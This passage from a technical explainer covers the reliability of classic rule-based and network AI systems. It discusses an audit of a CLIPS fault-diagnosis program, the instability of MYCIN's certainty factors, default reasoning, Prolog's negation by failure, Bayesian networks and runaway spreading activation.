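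The program failed in four of the 11 groups. In two of them the error was fairly mild. When the suspect side passed its backup test, the program reported a "coupled" failure, its message for when both sides pass, before testing the other side. It then completed the tests and recovered correctly. The failures with no command and with several commands were more serious.

The auditors also wanted to know which sequences of rules could occur, so that they could test each one. Rule bases have no fixed paths, so researchers had proposed graphs to show the possible sequences. A widely cited one connects two rules whenever a conclusion of one appears among the conditions of the other. This was useless for the backpack program because so many rules shared the same few facts that nearly every rule was connected to every other. A simple triggering graph would presumably have the same problem with any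 similar program.

Rushby and Crow therefore devised a stricter execution-flow graph. They drew an arrow between two rules only if the facts fitted and the rules' conditions didn't contradict each other. For the part of the program that recovers from a failure on side A, the graph contained four sequences that can happen, one for each possible result of the backup tests: both sides good, both bad, only A good, and only B good. It also contained eight that can't. Two of these came from careless coding, since the program used two separate facts to record whether side A was good or bad where one would have done. The other six appeared because the graph left out background knowledge, such as the assumption that only one side is under suspicion at a time. The auditors still had to examine all eight by hand, because any of them might have been a real error in the program.

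### What they found

When the pilot gives no command, no thruster should fire, so a thruster that does is clearly faulty. The program had rules for this case, but when there was no command, they sent it into an endless loop and it never reported the fault. This failure to terminate occurred in one of the simplest situations the program could face.

The program failed when given several commands at once because its developers had assumed that the pilot would give one at a time. They documented this assumption but didn't check it in the code. Each thruster rule fires when it finds a wrong signal for one particular command and requires every other command to be absent, so no thruster rule can match when the pilot gives two commands together. The program also has no rule for declaring the electronics sound in primary mode. It assumes they are sound if no rule has found a fault, so it reported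 normal operation without having tested anything.

Rushby and Crow recorded one run in which the input was close to nonsense. It combined a rotation with a movement along a different axis, and had the automatic attitude hold on while the gyro it depends on was off. The program fired five rules and reported that sides A and B were both on.

The real backpack accepted a rotation and a movement at the same time, so combined commands were an ordinary case. The auditors could excuse a simple program for not analysing them, but they objected that it appeared to work normally when its basic assumption was false. A conventional program can make the same mistake, but its author at least has to decide what happens when a test fails. When no rule in a rule base matches, nothing happens, and the author may never consider what that will mean to the user.

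The program came without a full specification, so Rushby and Crow reconstructed one from its behaviour. One clause requires the program to declare the electronics sound, without checking the signals, whenever there is more than one command. The program satisfies this clause, so verifying it against the reconstructed specification would not reveal the fault.

### The order of the rules on the page

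The error that puzzled the auditors most caused no wrong answers in the tests. They studied the rules at length but couldn't work out why.

Suppose side A fails in primary mode. The rule that detects the failure marks side A as suspect. A recovery rule then switches side B off, which puts the unit into backup mode. If side A's signals are also wrong in backup mode, one of a dozen test rules matches and will record a fault when it fires. But a recovery rule that marks side A as good matches at the same time, because nothing in working memory yet indicates a fault in backup mode. The program works only if the test rule fires first.

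Nothing in the rules ensured this. CLIPS allows rules to have different priorities, but these had the same one. The CLIPS documentation warned that if the same fact activates several rules of equal priority, which one fires first is not guaranteed. In practice, the version of CLIPS used for the program tended to fire whichever rule came earlier in the file, other things being equal, and the test rules came before the recovery rules.

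Rushby and Crow confirmed this by giving the program a case in which side A was faulty in both modes. With the rules in their original order, the program flagged side A as suspect, tested it and found it bad. When they moved the recovery rules ahead of the test rules, the program flagged side A as suspect, skipped the test and declared side A good.

The rule set wasn't confluent, and an undocumented behavior of one version of CLIPS was masking the problem. The auditors had hoped to prove that the program followed its recovery procedure whatever order the engine fired the rules in, but in some orders it did not.

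Ordinary tests will never reveal a fault like this, because every run on the same version of CLIPS gives the right answer. Each success strengthens the programmer's belief that earlier rules run first. Rushby and Crow thought this belief was reasonable given the authors' experience, and wondered how many others shared it. The fault would cause a failure only later, perhaps when NASA installed a new version of CLIPS or when somebody reordered the rules to tidy the file.

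As a simple precaution, they proposed a test mode in which CLIPS would put rules of equal priority in random order. This would have a good chance of exposing this sort of fault in an afternoon, though it would not prove confluence. The programmer could also have removed the dependence on rule order by recording each stage of the procedure in working memory, so that the rule declaring side A good couldn't match until the test was over.

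This finding counts against a common argument for rules. Rushby and Crow quote a paper, also from 1990, in which Chee and Power write that a programmer can change the knowledge base "without worrying about the flow of control". Davis and King had likewise expected many rule-based systems to keep working more or less reasonably as rules were removed one by one. The auditors got their result without removing or rewording any rule.

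### Copying and spelling

The remaining errors were more ordinary. The backpack could hold its attitude automatically, using its gyro to detect unwanted rotation and firing thrusters to correct it. The rules for checking these corrections should apply when attitude hold is on, but four of them, all for a positive roll, required it to be off. These four could never match while it was on, so a wrong thruster signal during that correction would apparently have gone unnoticed.

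All four rules covered the same movement in different modes, which suggests that somebody made the mistake once and copied it. A reader is unlikely to spot it, because the rule base contains 72 almost identical thruster rules and each looks fine on its own.

The auditors also found a rule that added "checking thruster" to working memory when it should have added "checking thrusters". Conventional languages often catch such slips because programmers have to declare names before using them, but CLIPS accepted any new phrase as a new fact. Since rules affect each other only through working memory, one missing letter can stop one rule from triggering another without producing an error message. The auditors also found four facts that rules added but no other rule used, and two different rules with the same name. The checking tool can find many of these problems, but it doesn't seem to have been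 widely available when the program was written.

### Fifteen hundred lines against a hundred

Rushby and Crow came to suspect that rules were the wrong way to write this program, and tested the idea by rewriting it in BASIC. They chose BASIC because it offered little more help with structure than CLIPS did. Without the tank and thruster tests, the CLIPS version had 97 rules and took up 1,467 lines, not counting comments and blank lines, while the BASIC version needed about 100 lines.

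The difference comes mostly from repetition. In BASIC, one piece of code can compare the expected thrusters with the actual ones for every command. CLIPS had no such procedures, so the programmers wrote the comparison out again for each command, side and mode. If NASA had changed which thrusters respond to which command, someone would have had to edit a large proportion of the rules. The programmers chose repetition because they wanted the program to run fast, and the auditors agreed that it probably did.

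The comparison is less even than the line counts suggest. Rushby and Crow wrote their version after studying the original in detail, which made it easier to keep short. They presented it strictly as a proof of concept and hadn't checked its behaviour for every kind of command. Their BASIC program shows that the job was small and that much of the CLIPS version's bulk came from the language, but not that the program itself was safe.

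Changing the programming language would not have corrected the program's strategy either. The auditors thought that if one side of the real backpack failed in primary mode, it would almost certainly fail in backup mode as well, so it would be safer to switch straight to the other side. The CLIPS program always tested the suspect side first, which exposed the pilot to the risk of wrong thruster firings during the test. The BASIC version also tested both sides in backup mode.

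### How far the verdict reaches

Rushby and Crow doubted that rule languages such as CLIPS were suitable for handling faults in critical systems. A program capable enough for the real backpack would have to be far larger than the prototype, and they didn't believe any known technique could assure its reliability if it were written in CLIPS. They wrote that it was a "dangerous, but widespread, delusion" to think people can understand rules without knowing how the engine runs them. They advised NASA to re-examine every rule-based program it intended for critical use, and to consider rewriting as conventional software any that didn't need rules.

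That is a lot to conclude from one program, and the auditors acknowledged how unusual it was. McDonnell Douglas had built it as a demonstration and hadn't tested it thoroughly, so its error count is a poor guide to how many errors a finished product would contain. But its developers had described the project as a serious attempt to apply AI to what would ultimately be a critical task, and the auditors judged it on those terms.

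The task also suited rules badly, because it consists of looking up values in a table and then carrying out fixed steps in a fixed order. Expert systems usually search among many possible answers, guided by rules of thumb, but this program did no such search. Rushby and Crow decided that it wasn't AI software in any meaningful sense. They accepted that the exact order in which rules fire is generally unimportant when a problem does suit rules. MYCIN generally fired every matching rule, so the order in which its rules were written was much less likely to matter.

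So the audit is weak evidence about programs for medical diagnosis. It is more worrying for spacecraft and process plants, because the feature that made the task awkward is normal there. Dealing with a fault means switching something off, testing it, waiting, and switching to something else, in the right order. Rushby and Crow argued that any rule-based program for this work will have to imitate a procedure and will depend on how the engine chooses its next rule. Programmers can control that choice with explicit priorities, as the CLIPS documentation advised. The backpack program already used eight levels of priority, enough for the checking tool to issue a warning, and it would have needed more to make the order safe.

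## When does a small change in the evidence overturn the conclusion?

Inference is unstable when a very small change in the input or the stored knowledge produces a very different conclusion. Suppose the coolant system counts any pressure below 2.0 bar as low. It leaves the valve open at a reading of 2.01 and closes it at 1.99, even if the gauge is only accurate to 0.05. Any program that must choose between two actions has a boundary like this, and some sensitivity is desirable, since one clear laboratory result ought to change a doctor's mind. Instability is a serious problem when the change that alters the conclusion is smaller than the likely error in the evidence.

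A small change in the evidence can overturn a rule-based system's conclusion because of the arithmetic it uses to combine uncertain evidence, rules that allow exceptions, or shortcuts in its inference engine.

### MYCIN's arithmetic

MYCIN originally kept two running totals for each hypothesis. The measure of belief, MB, combined the rules that supported the hypothesis, and the measure of disbelief, MD, combined the rules that opposed it. Both ran from 0 to 1. A new supporting rule of strength x closed part of the remaining gap to 1:

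MB(new) = MB + x(1 − MB)

MD grew in the same way, and the certainty factor was the difference between them:

CF = MB − MD

When one conclusion served as evidence for another, MYCIN multiplied the first conclusion's certainty factor by the strength of the rule connecting them. If a leak had a factor of 0.5, and a rule of strength 0.7 led from a leak to a worn seal, the worn seal received 0.35. The program also ignored evidence with a factor below 0.2, to avoid asking doctors about weak leads.

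*Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter in Buchanan and Shortliffe's 1984 book on MYCIN, describes what happened when one rule opposed a strongly supported hypothesis. Eight rules of strength 0.6 bring MB to about 0.999. If one opposing rule of strength 0.8 then fires, the certainty factor is 0.999 − 0.8 = 0.199, just under the cut-off, so MYCIN discards the hypothesis. Had the expert given the opposing rule 0.79, a difference too small for any doctor to judge from medical evidence, the result would have been 0.209 and MYCIN would have kept the hypothesis.

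MYCIN's measure of belief in a hypothesis can't exceed 1, so an opposing rule with a strength of 0.8 limits the certainty factor to 0.2, however many rules favour the hypothesis. The chapter reports that this occasionally led MYCIN to incorrect inferences.

Bill van Melle, a member of the project, replaced the formula, and from about 1977 the project's systems used his version. It combines two certainty factors X and Y directly:

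- if both are positive, CF = X + Y − XY;
- if both are negative, CF = X + Y + XY;
- if they have opposite signs, CF = (X + Y) / (1 − min(|X|, |Y|)).

In the same case, the new formula gives 0.199 / 0.2 = 0.995, which the book prints as 0.99. Changing the opposing rule's value to 0.79 now makes almost no difference.

The revision reduced the sensitivity but didn't remove it. When support is 0.99, raising opposition from 0.9 to 0.999 moves the certainty factor from 0.9 to −0.9, turning strong belief into strong disbelief. If one rule proves a hypothesis and another disproves it, the formula divides zero by zero.

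### What did the numbers mean?

Shortliffe and Buchanan originally defined certainty factors in terms of probability. A positive factor measured how far the evidence moved a hypothesis from its starting probability towards 1, as a fraction of the full distance, and a negative factor measured the same for movement towards 0. Heckerman (2013) showed in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, first presented in 1985, that this definition makes the order of the evidence matter.

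He started with a probability of 0.4 and two pieces of evidence, with certainty factors of 0.7 and −0.5. If the favourable evidence comes first, it raises the probability to 0.82, and the unfavourable evidence then halves it to 0.41. In the opposite order, the probability falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76. MYCIN's formulas for combining certainty factors gave the same answer in either order, but only because they didn't follow from the factors' definition.

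Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, pointed out that a program that ranks hypotheses by certainty factor can put a less likely disease first. Suppose some evidence raises the probability of one disease from 0.8 to 0.9 and of another from 0.2 to 0.8. The first disease is still more likely, but its certainty factor is only 0.5, because the evidence closed half of its gap to certainty. The second disease's factor is 0.75, because the evidence closed three quarters of its gap.

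Heckerman found a definition that does fit the revised formula. It uses the likelihood ratio λ, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Evidence with λ = 5 multiplies the odds on the hypothesis by five. He defined the certainty factor as 1 − 1/λ when λ is at least 1, and as λ − 1 when it is smaller.

With this definition, van Melle's formula follows exactly from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given evidence. Support of 0.999 multiplies the odds by 1,000 and opposition of 0.8 divides them by 5. Together they multiply the odds by 200, giving combined support of 1 − 1/200, or 0.995. This derivation assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent of each other both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false.

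### Counting one observation twice

Suppose a low reading on the coolant system's pressure gauge supports a diagnosis of a leak through two chains of rules, one through "the circuit is losing water" and the other through "the pump is drawing air". Each chain gives the leak a certainty factor of 0.6. The combined factor is 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.36 = 0.84, as if two instruments had agreed, but both chains are wrong if the one gauge is stuck. The reading should multiply the odds of a leak by 2.5, but counting it twice multiplies them by 6.25.

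*The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016) gives the example of radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands had died after the Chernobyl disaster. The three reports would be strong evidence if they were independent, but much weaker if they all came from one telephone interview. The certainty-factor formulas give the same result in both cases. MYCIN's network contained multiple paths from the same evidence to a hypothesis, and its designers added special procedures to deal with them.

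The way an author divides knowledge into rules can also change the answer. A single rule of strength 0.5 that concludes D if A, B or C is true gives D a certainty factor of 0.5 when all three are true. People writing rules for MYCIN were encouraged to split such knowledge into three separate rules, which together give D 0.875. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* acknowledges this discrepancy but doubts that it mattered much in practice. It also notes that support approaches certainty quickly even when every rule is weak. For example, ten rules of strength 0.1 combine to give 0.65.

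Independence is also hard to achieve. Heckerman considers a program that identifies an unknown aircraft from its speed, size and heat output. These clues might well be independent for any one type of aircraft, but the formula also requires them to be independent among all aircraft of other types. In this mixed group, size and speed are related because airliners tend to be large and fighters tend to be fast. He concludes that the assumptions are essentially impossible to satisfy when there are more than two possible answers.

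Evidence can interact in ways that no single formula will capture. In 1976 Bill Clancey, then a student on the MYCIN project, tried writing three rules for deciding whether to carry an umbrella:

- if the forecast gives a 20% chance of rain, expect rain (0.1);
- if it is summer, expect rain (−0.9);
- if there are many clouds, expect rain (0.1).

When all three rules applied, MYCIN's original arithmetic gave −0.71. Clancey thought the right answer was about 0.5, because clouds and a forecast of rain are unusual in a Californian summer and are therefore stronger evidence. The revised formula gave −0.88, which is even further from his estimate. He wrote that he had assumed for too long that a rule was independent of others because it looked like a separate object.

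A program can even get the direction of the evidence's effect wrong. In another of Heckerman's examples, Mr Holmes has a burglar alarm that earthquakes sometimes set off. One rule leads from an earthquake to the alarm, and another from the alarm to a burglary. Both are reasonable, but if Holmes hears about an earthquake on the radio, the program chains them together and gives "burglary" a factor above 0.9. The earthquake would actually explain the alarm and make a burglary less likely. An author could add a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary, but that rule fails when nobody has reported an alarm, because the earthquake then has no bearing on burglary.

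### How much did it matter in practice?

Despite these defects, MYCIN had compared well with specialists, and its designers wondered whether the exact numbers mattered much. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper tested this by repeatedly running ten meningitis cases from the system's formal evaluation, each time rounding every rule's certainty factor to a coarser scale. The original scale had 1,000 steps between 0 and 1, while a five-step scale allowed only the positive values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. MYCIN still combined the rounded factors with its usual formula.

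The table shows how many of the ten cases changed, according to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*:

| Steps in the scale | Cases with a different list of organisms | Cases in which the treatment also changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

Rounding each rule's strength to a five-step scale could shift it by as much as 0.1, but MYCIN still recommended the same drugs in all ten cases. Even on a two-step scale, where a rule's strength could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, the recommended drugs stayed the same in seven of the ten.

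Clancey's analysis gives several reasons why MYCIN could recommend the right treatment despite errors. Most chains of reasoning were short, so errors had little chance to multiply. A single rule often settled a conclusion, so the combining formula played no part. And one drug works against many organisms, so the program could get the list of organisms wrong and still recommend the right treatment. Adams had also guessed that short chains and simple hypotheses protected MYCIN, and he warned that the same method might fail in other fields.

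Victor Yu, the doctor who wrote the meningitis rules, had objected in 1976 to the idea that MYCIN was insensitive to its numbers. He had deliberately made many of his rules weak, with strengths in increments of 0.05, and relied on several of them combining to pass the 0.2 cut-off. Two rules at 0.1 combine to 0.19 and fail, while one at 0.1 and one at 0.15 combine to 0.235 and pass. The experiment partly supports him, since the list of organisms changed in three of ten cases at five steps. But his concern was correct treatment, which was less sensitive than he expected.

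This is good evidence that rough numbers can be good enough for choosing antibiotics, but limited evidence about anything else. The experiment used only ten cases, and rounding every number to the same scale isn't the same as getting one important number badly wrong. It also left the patients' data and the rules' conditions unchanged, so it couldn't show the effect of a mistaken laboratory result or a missing rule. A plant controller may have no equivalent of a drug that covers several diagnoses, since closing the valve is right for a leak but wrong for a stuck gauge.

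### Rules that allow exceptions

A new fact can reverse a program's conclusion even when the program uses no numbers. Many hand-written rules are defaults, which hold unless something else is true. With such rules, a new fact can remove an earlier conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic, and any further conclusions that depend on it may have to be withdrawn too.

The standard example of conflicting defaults is the Nixon diamond. Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally aren't, and Richard Nixon was both. (In a diagram, the two paths from Nixon to pacifism form a diamond.) If a program applies the Quaker rule first, it concludes that he was a pacifist, and this blocks the Republican rule. If it applies the Republican rule first, it reaches the opposite conclusion. Either set of beliefs is stable because every belief in it has support and no rule calls for a change. The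 rules give no reason to prefer one set over the other, so the order in which the program happens to apply them can determine its conclusion.

A self-defeating rule has the opposite problem. Its simplest form is "conclude P if P is not believed". If P is not among the program's beliefs, the rule adds it. Once P is added, the rule no longer applies and P loses its only support, so no stable set of beliefs exists.

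Nobody would write that rule on purpose, but two sensible rules can amount to the same thing:

1. If the gauge reads low and there is no reason to doubt it, conclude that there is a leak.
2. If there is a leak but the flow is normal, doubt the gauge.

Suppose a program infers a leak from a low gauge reading unless it has reason to doubt the gauge. If the gauge reads low and the flow is normal, the program first concludes that there is a leak. A leak combined with normal flow gives it reason to doubt the gauge, so it withdraws that conclusion. Without a leak, it has no reason to doubt the gauge, so it concludes again that there is a leak, and the cycle repeats. If the flow drops slightly below normal, the reason for doubt no longer applies and the program settles on a leak. If a technician reports that the gauge is faulty, the program has a separate reason to doubt it and settles on no leak.

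From the late 1970s, researchers built truth-maintenance systems, which record the reasons for each belief like these, including anything the program must *not* believe for the reason to hold. The record for the leak would show that the program must believe the reading is low and must not believe the gauge is suspect. When a fact changes, the system uses these records to find and withdraw any belief that has lost its support.

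Given the Nixon diamond, a system of this kind typically settles on one of the two stable sets and keeps it until new information forces a change. Two copies of the program with the same rules and facts can therefore hold opposite beliefs if the facts arrived in a different order. If the author has declared the two conclusions contradictory, the system can trace them back to the defaults behind them and withdraw one of those defaults, but the author has to specify which default matters more.

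A self-defeating rule, whose conclusion invalidates its own conditions, prevents the system from reaching a stable answer. A simple design keeps adding and withdrawing the same belief forever, while a more careful one detects the loop and reports an error. The report is useful during testing, but in an emergency, an operator who needs to know whether to close a valve gets only a warning about the rules.

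Assumption-based truth-maintenance systems avoid choosing too early by recording every set of assumptions under which a conclusion holds. For Nixon, such a system would report that he was a pacifist if the Quaker default holds, that he wasn't if the Republican default holds, and that the two defaults can't both apply. This represents the conflict more accurately, but a controller still has to act on one answer, and tracking the assumptions can take a lot of computation, since 20 of them have more than a million combinations. In its basic form, such a system also has no "unless" conditions, so it can't express a self-defeating rule.

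*Default Reasoning as Likelihood Reasoning* (Rich, 1983) argued for treating defaults as statements of likelihood, much as MYCIN did. The rule that Quakers are pacifists might have a strength of 0.8, and the rule that Republicans are not might have a strength of −0.7. The revised formula then gives 0.33, a weak lean towards pacifism that doesn't depend on the order of the rules. This seems better than an arbitrary choice between them, but the conclusion again depends on the exact numbers. Changing the second rule to −0.76 lowers the result to 0.17, which is below MYCIN's cut-off.

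### When the engine gets the logic wrong

An engine can also be unsound, as Prolog's is without the occurs check. Standard Prolog now offers a separate matching operation that includes the check, but the programmer has to remember to use it.

Prolog's treatment of "not" causes a more common problem. Prolog counts any statement it can't prove as false, a convention called negation by failure. This works well for a railway timetable, where a train that isn't listed presumably doesn't run. It's riskier in a plant, because if a broken cable stops all fault reports, the program will conclude that there are no faults. The program for the astronaut's backpack similarly reported normal operation because no rule had found anything wrong.

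Even when the records are complete, negation by failure can produce a false conclusion. Here is a small Prolog program for choosing a pump:

```
usable(X) :- \+ faulty(X), pump(X).
pump(a).
pump(b).
```

The first line defines X as usable if Prolog can't prove that X is faulty and if X is a pump. The other lines list a and b as pumps. Suppose an operator asks whether any pump is usable. Prolog first tries to prove that something is faulty. It has no record of a fault, so it moves on to the next condition, finds pump a and returns yes.

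Now pump a breaks down, and the operator adds the fact `faulty(a)`. Prolog again tries to prove that something is faulty, and this time it succeeds. The "not" condition therefore fails before Prolog checks pump b, and Prolog concludes that no pump is usable. If another rule shuts the plant down when no pump is usable, the plant will shut down even though pump b works.

Swapping the two conditions fixes the problem, because Prolog then picks a pump before checking whether that pump is faulty. In logic, "A and B" means the same as "B and A", so a reviewer who reads the rule as a logical statement will see nothing wrong with it. The rule would also pass a test in which no faults are recorded. Some engines avoid the error by postponing a "not" condition until they know which object it refers to.

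### Finding the sensitive numbers

Sensitivity analysis means slightly changing a program's inputs or stored numbers and checking how its conclusions respond. Clancey and Cooper's experiment was a broad version, because they changed all the rule strengths at once. Changing them one at a time shows which ones affect the conclusions.

Under the original MYCIN formula, a hypothesis with eight supporting rules at 0.6 and one opposing rule at 0.8 falls just below the cut-off. Lowering any one of the supporting rules to 0.5 has almost no effect, but lowering the opposing rule to 0.79 moves the hypothesis above the cut-off. An expert with limited time should therefore review the opposing rule first.

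The analysis can be badly misleading if it varies only the strengths of rules. In the example of the single gauge with two chains, lowering one chain from 0.6 to 0.5 reduces the support for a leak only from 0.84 to 0.80, so the conclusion looks solid. But changing the gauge reading to normal removes all of the support. A tester therefore has to vary the observations too, including in combination, since two instruments that share a power supply may fail together. There are soon too many combinations to try them all. Varying the numbers also won't reveal that a rule is missing.

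### What Bayesian networks repair

A Bayesian network, which Heckerman calls a belief network, directly represents the dependence between pieces of evidence. Its nodes are uncertain statements, and its arrows show which statements directly influence others. The network's builder gives each node a probability for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. The program then calculates the other probabilities using the laws of probability.

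In the network for Mr Holmes, burglary and earthquake both point to the alarm, and the alarm points to telephone calls from two neighbours who say they can hear it. An earthquake also points to a radio report. Heckerman gives a burglary a starting probability of 0.01%. Calculated from his figures, this probability rises to about 0.16% after the two calls, then falls to about 0.06% after the radio report. If nobody has called, the radio report doesn't change the probability of a burglary, and none of these effects needed a hand-written rule.

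The example also shows how easily a user could misread a certainty factor. The two calls multiply the odds of a burglary by 16, which corresponds to a factor of 0.94, the same value the original rules gave. This is correct as a measure of change, but a user who took it for a probability would call the police when the chance of a burglary was less than 1 in 500.

Networks also suit the way experts think. According to Heckerman, doctors find it easier to estimate how often a disease causes a symptom than how strongly a symptom points to a disease. MYCIN's rules needed the second kind of estimate, but an author can build a network from either. Shortliffe, who had helped invent certainty factors, came to support this approach. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, he and Heckerman described the limits of certainty factors and called networks a promising way to build practical expert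 systems.

A network requires more numbers. The alarm needs four probabilities because it has two possible causes, and without some simplifying assumption, a node with ten true-or-false causes would need 1,024. A network can also give wrong results if its designer misses a connection. If two reports come from the same interview and the designer draws them as separate, the program will count the interview twice, just as MYCIN's formulas would.

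A network can also reach the wrong conclusion because the probabilities entered into it are wrong. Suppose that one coolant circuit in 1,000 has a leak, and that a leak always makes the gauge read low. The flow stays normal in 5% of leaking circuits and 99% of sound ones. The network's developer assumes that the gauge falsely reads low in one sound circuit out of 100,000. If the gauge reads low while the flow is normal, the network puts the probability of a leak at 83%. If the gauge actually reads low in one sound circuit out of 100, the correct figure is about 0.5%. The program calculates correctly in both cases, but it will still recommend closing the valve on a sound circuit if the developer overestimated the gauge's reliability.

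## How does activation run away in an associative network?

Spreading activation has no built-in upper limit, unlike the probabilities in a Bayesian network, which cannot exceed 1. In an associative network, "leak" passes activation to "low pressure", which passes some of it back, so "leak" has more to pass on at the next step. A loop like this can return the effect of one gauge reading to the same node repeatedly, whereas chained rules might count the reading twice.

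Activation runs away when it grows or spreads until it no longer separates relevant nodes from irrelevant ones. This can be harder to notice than rules that fire endlessly, because the program may still stop on time and produce a ranked list.

### The arithmetic of one step

In the simplest version, the program updates every node at each step by adding up what the node keeps, what it receives from linked nodes, and any outside input:

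new activity = (1 − g) × old activity + a × (total activity of linked nodes) + input

Here g is the decay rate, the share of its activity that a node loses at each step, and a is the strength of each link. For the whole network, the same update is

X(t + 1) = MX(t) + C, where M = (1 − g)I + aW.

X lists the activity of every node and C lists the inputs. W is a table with a 1 wherever two nodes are linked and a 0 elsewhere, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves every activity unchanged. If the network starts at zero and the input stays constant, then after t steps

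X(t) = C + MC + M²C + … + M^(t−1)C.

For some patterns of activity, applying M multiplies every node's activity by the same number, an eigenvalue of M written λ. If every link is equally strong in both directions, any input is a mixture of these patterns, and each pattern contributes its share of the input multiplied by 1 + λ + λ² + … This sum approaches 1/(1 − λ) if the magnitude of λ is below 1, and otherwise never settles. Activity therefore stays bounded for every constant input only if the largest eigenvalue magnitude of M is below 1. *Transient Signal Propagation in Heterogeneous Networks under Various Inputs* (2025) gives the same condition for such a series to converge.

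If every node has exactly m links, the largest eigenvalue is 1 − g + am. When all nodes are equally active, each keeps a fraction 1 − g of its own activity and receives a fraction a of the activity of each of its m neighbours, so activity is multiplied by 1 − g + am at each step.

Take a decay rate of 0.2 and a link strength of 0.05, and feed one unit of input into the network at every step. The totals depend heavily on the number of links:

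| Links per node | Growth factor | Total activity after 50 steps | Total activity after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 18 | 20 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 50 | 100 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 209 | 2,610 |

With three links per node, the total settles at 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20 times the input. With four links, decay removes exactly as much as the links add, so the total rises by one unit each step. With five links, the total eventually doubles about every 14 steps.

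If the input came from a faulty gauge and a technician disconnects it, the activity it caused doesn't always die out. With three links per node, the activity halves about every 14 steps. With four, it stays constant, and with five, it keeps doubling.

An author who adds links between related concepts could take a network from three links per node to five without making any single questionable decision, since each link has the same modest strength as before. Tests of the earlier version would show a stable network, although it would take longer to settle as it approached the stability boundary.

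### Hubs and ceilings

The average number of links can be misleading because some concepts in real networks have many more links than others. Suppose "pump" is linked to 25 other concepts, none of which has any other link. These 26 nodes average fewer than two links each, yet their activity grows by a factor of 1.05 per step, the same as in the network with five links per node. This happens because "pump" sends activity to 25 neighbours at once, and all 25 send some back.

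For any network of this type, the growth factor is 1 − g + aλ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of W. A designer can recalculate it whenever the links change. A simpler but stricter rule is to allow each node at most three links, which guarantees stability with these values of a and g but would rule out many useful networks.

Capping each node's activity, say at 1, stops it from growing forever, but in a connected network with five links per node, any lasting input still eventually brings every node to the cap. Suppose the network had settled with some nodes below the cap. At each step, the least active node would lose 20% of its activity and gain at least 25% from its five neighbours, which are all at least as active. Its activity would still be rising, so the network couldn't have settled.

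Once every node is at the cap, their activities no longer distinguish relevant nodes from irrelevant ones. *Leveraging Spreading Activation for Improved Document Retrieval in Knowledge-Graph-Based RAG Systems* (Pavlović, Krész and Hajdu, 2025) includes a milder example. Its program uses a network of people and places to find documents that help a language model answer questions. The example question asks for the capital of a county bordering the one where Erik Jensen was born. With a cap of 1, eight of the ten highest-ranked nodes tied at 1, while Green Bay, the end of the chain of facts needed for the answer, came tenth with 0.90.

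The ranking was still useful, because spreading activation was the only one of three methods to include all five necessary nodes in its top ten. But it didn't distinguish most of them from their irrelevant neighbours. Pavlović and colleagues warn that without further adjustment, nearly every node could become strongly activated and the language model would receive far too much text. They therefore rescale each link's weight w to (w − 0.4)/0.6, which reduces 0.7 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.17, so weak links lose proportionally more than strong ones. They chose 0.4 by trying samples of about ten questions, which is weak evidence for a setting that affects every result.

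### Growth in strength and growth in reach

Activity can become very strong in a small part of a network without reaching the rest. In 1987 Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg predicted that in large networks, both the strength of activity and how far it spreads would change abruptly as the network's settings changed. Physicists call such a change a phase transition, as when water freezes.

The prediction about reach comes from a simple model of branching, which Luu (2017), in *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence*, explains. Suppose each node that activity reaches leads on average to z new ones. Activity then reaches z nodes one link from the source, z² nodes two links away, and so on. The expected total, including the source, is

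1 + z + z² + … = 1/(1 − z) when z is below 1.

This gives 2 nodes when z is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. When z is 1 or more, the total has no limit in an infinite network. If the links are random, z is roughly the average number of links per node, so the change should come at about one link per node.

Shrager, Hogg and Huberman (1987) tested the prediction by simulation in *Observation of Phase Transitions in Spreading Activation Networks*. They placed random links among 100 nodes, fed a constant input into one of them, and applied the same update rule, except that each node divided its outgoing activity among its neighbours. This meant that *a* now stood for the total activity a node sent out instead of the amount sent along each link. The growth factor for connected nodes was therefore 1 − *g* + *a*, and growth should begin when *a* exceeded *g*, however many links there were.

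The theory predicts these outcomes:

| | Fewer than one link per node on average | More than one link per node on average |
|---|---|---|
| a less than g | Activity settles and stays near the source | Activity settles and stays near the source |
| a greater than g | Activity grows without limit in a small cluster | Activity grows without limit and spreads far through the network |

The researchers ran four experiments of 25 trials each. They stopped a trial when total activity changed by less than 0.001 between steps or reached an upper bound, which they took to mean that the network would not settle.

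The researchers tested reach in two experiments, one with an upper bound of 10 and the other with 1,000. In both, they set a to 0.6 and g to 0.4 and increased the number of links from 20 to 100. Since each link has two ends, 50 links among 100 nodes give an average of one link per node. The fraction of active nodes rose as they added links, although the small size of the network smoothed out the jump. To locate the change more precisely, they measured how much this fraction varied between trials relative to its average. This relative variation peaked at about 50 links, as predicted.

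The other two experiments tested strength, with 20 links in one and 70 in the other. The researchers raised a from 0.4 to 0.6 while lowering g from 0.6 to 0.4. The network settled whenever a was smaller than g, but once a exceeded g, total activity suddenly began to grow towards the upper bound of 100. Trials took longest near the boundary, so a designer could treat unusually slow settling as a warning that a network is close to running away.

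Above the boundary, the average final total was around 30 with 20 links and 75 with 70 links. The researchers attributed the difference to the larger number of connected nodes. A source with no links can't start a runaway, and a randomly chosen source has no links in about two thirds of networks with 20 links, compared with about a quarter of those with 70.

These experiments confirm that the transitions appear even in small networks, but they used an idealised model with random links and no cap on each node's activity. Real knowledge networks have hubs, so their boundaries may lie elsewhere. The practical warning from Shrager and colleagues is still sound. They noted that people usually experimented with small networks and assumed larger ones would behave the same way, and that some programs learn by adding links. Such a program could cross a boundary during use, long after its last test.

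### The same ranking for every question

Bounded activity isn't necessarily useful. In *Pure spreading activation is pointless*, Berthold, Brandes and colleagues (2009) showed that without constraints, the final result doesn't depend on the query. They concluded that the designer's choice of constraints is crucial to the outcome, although people often treat it as a matter of convenience.

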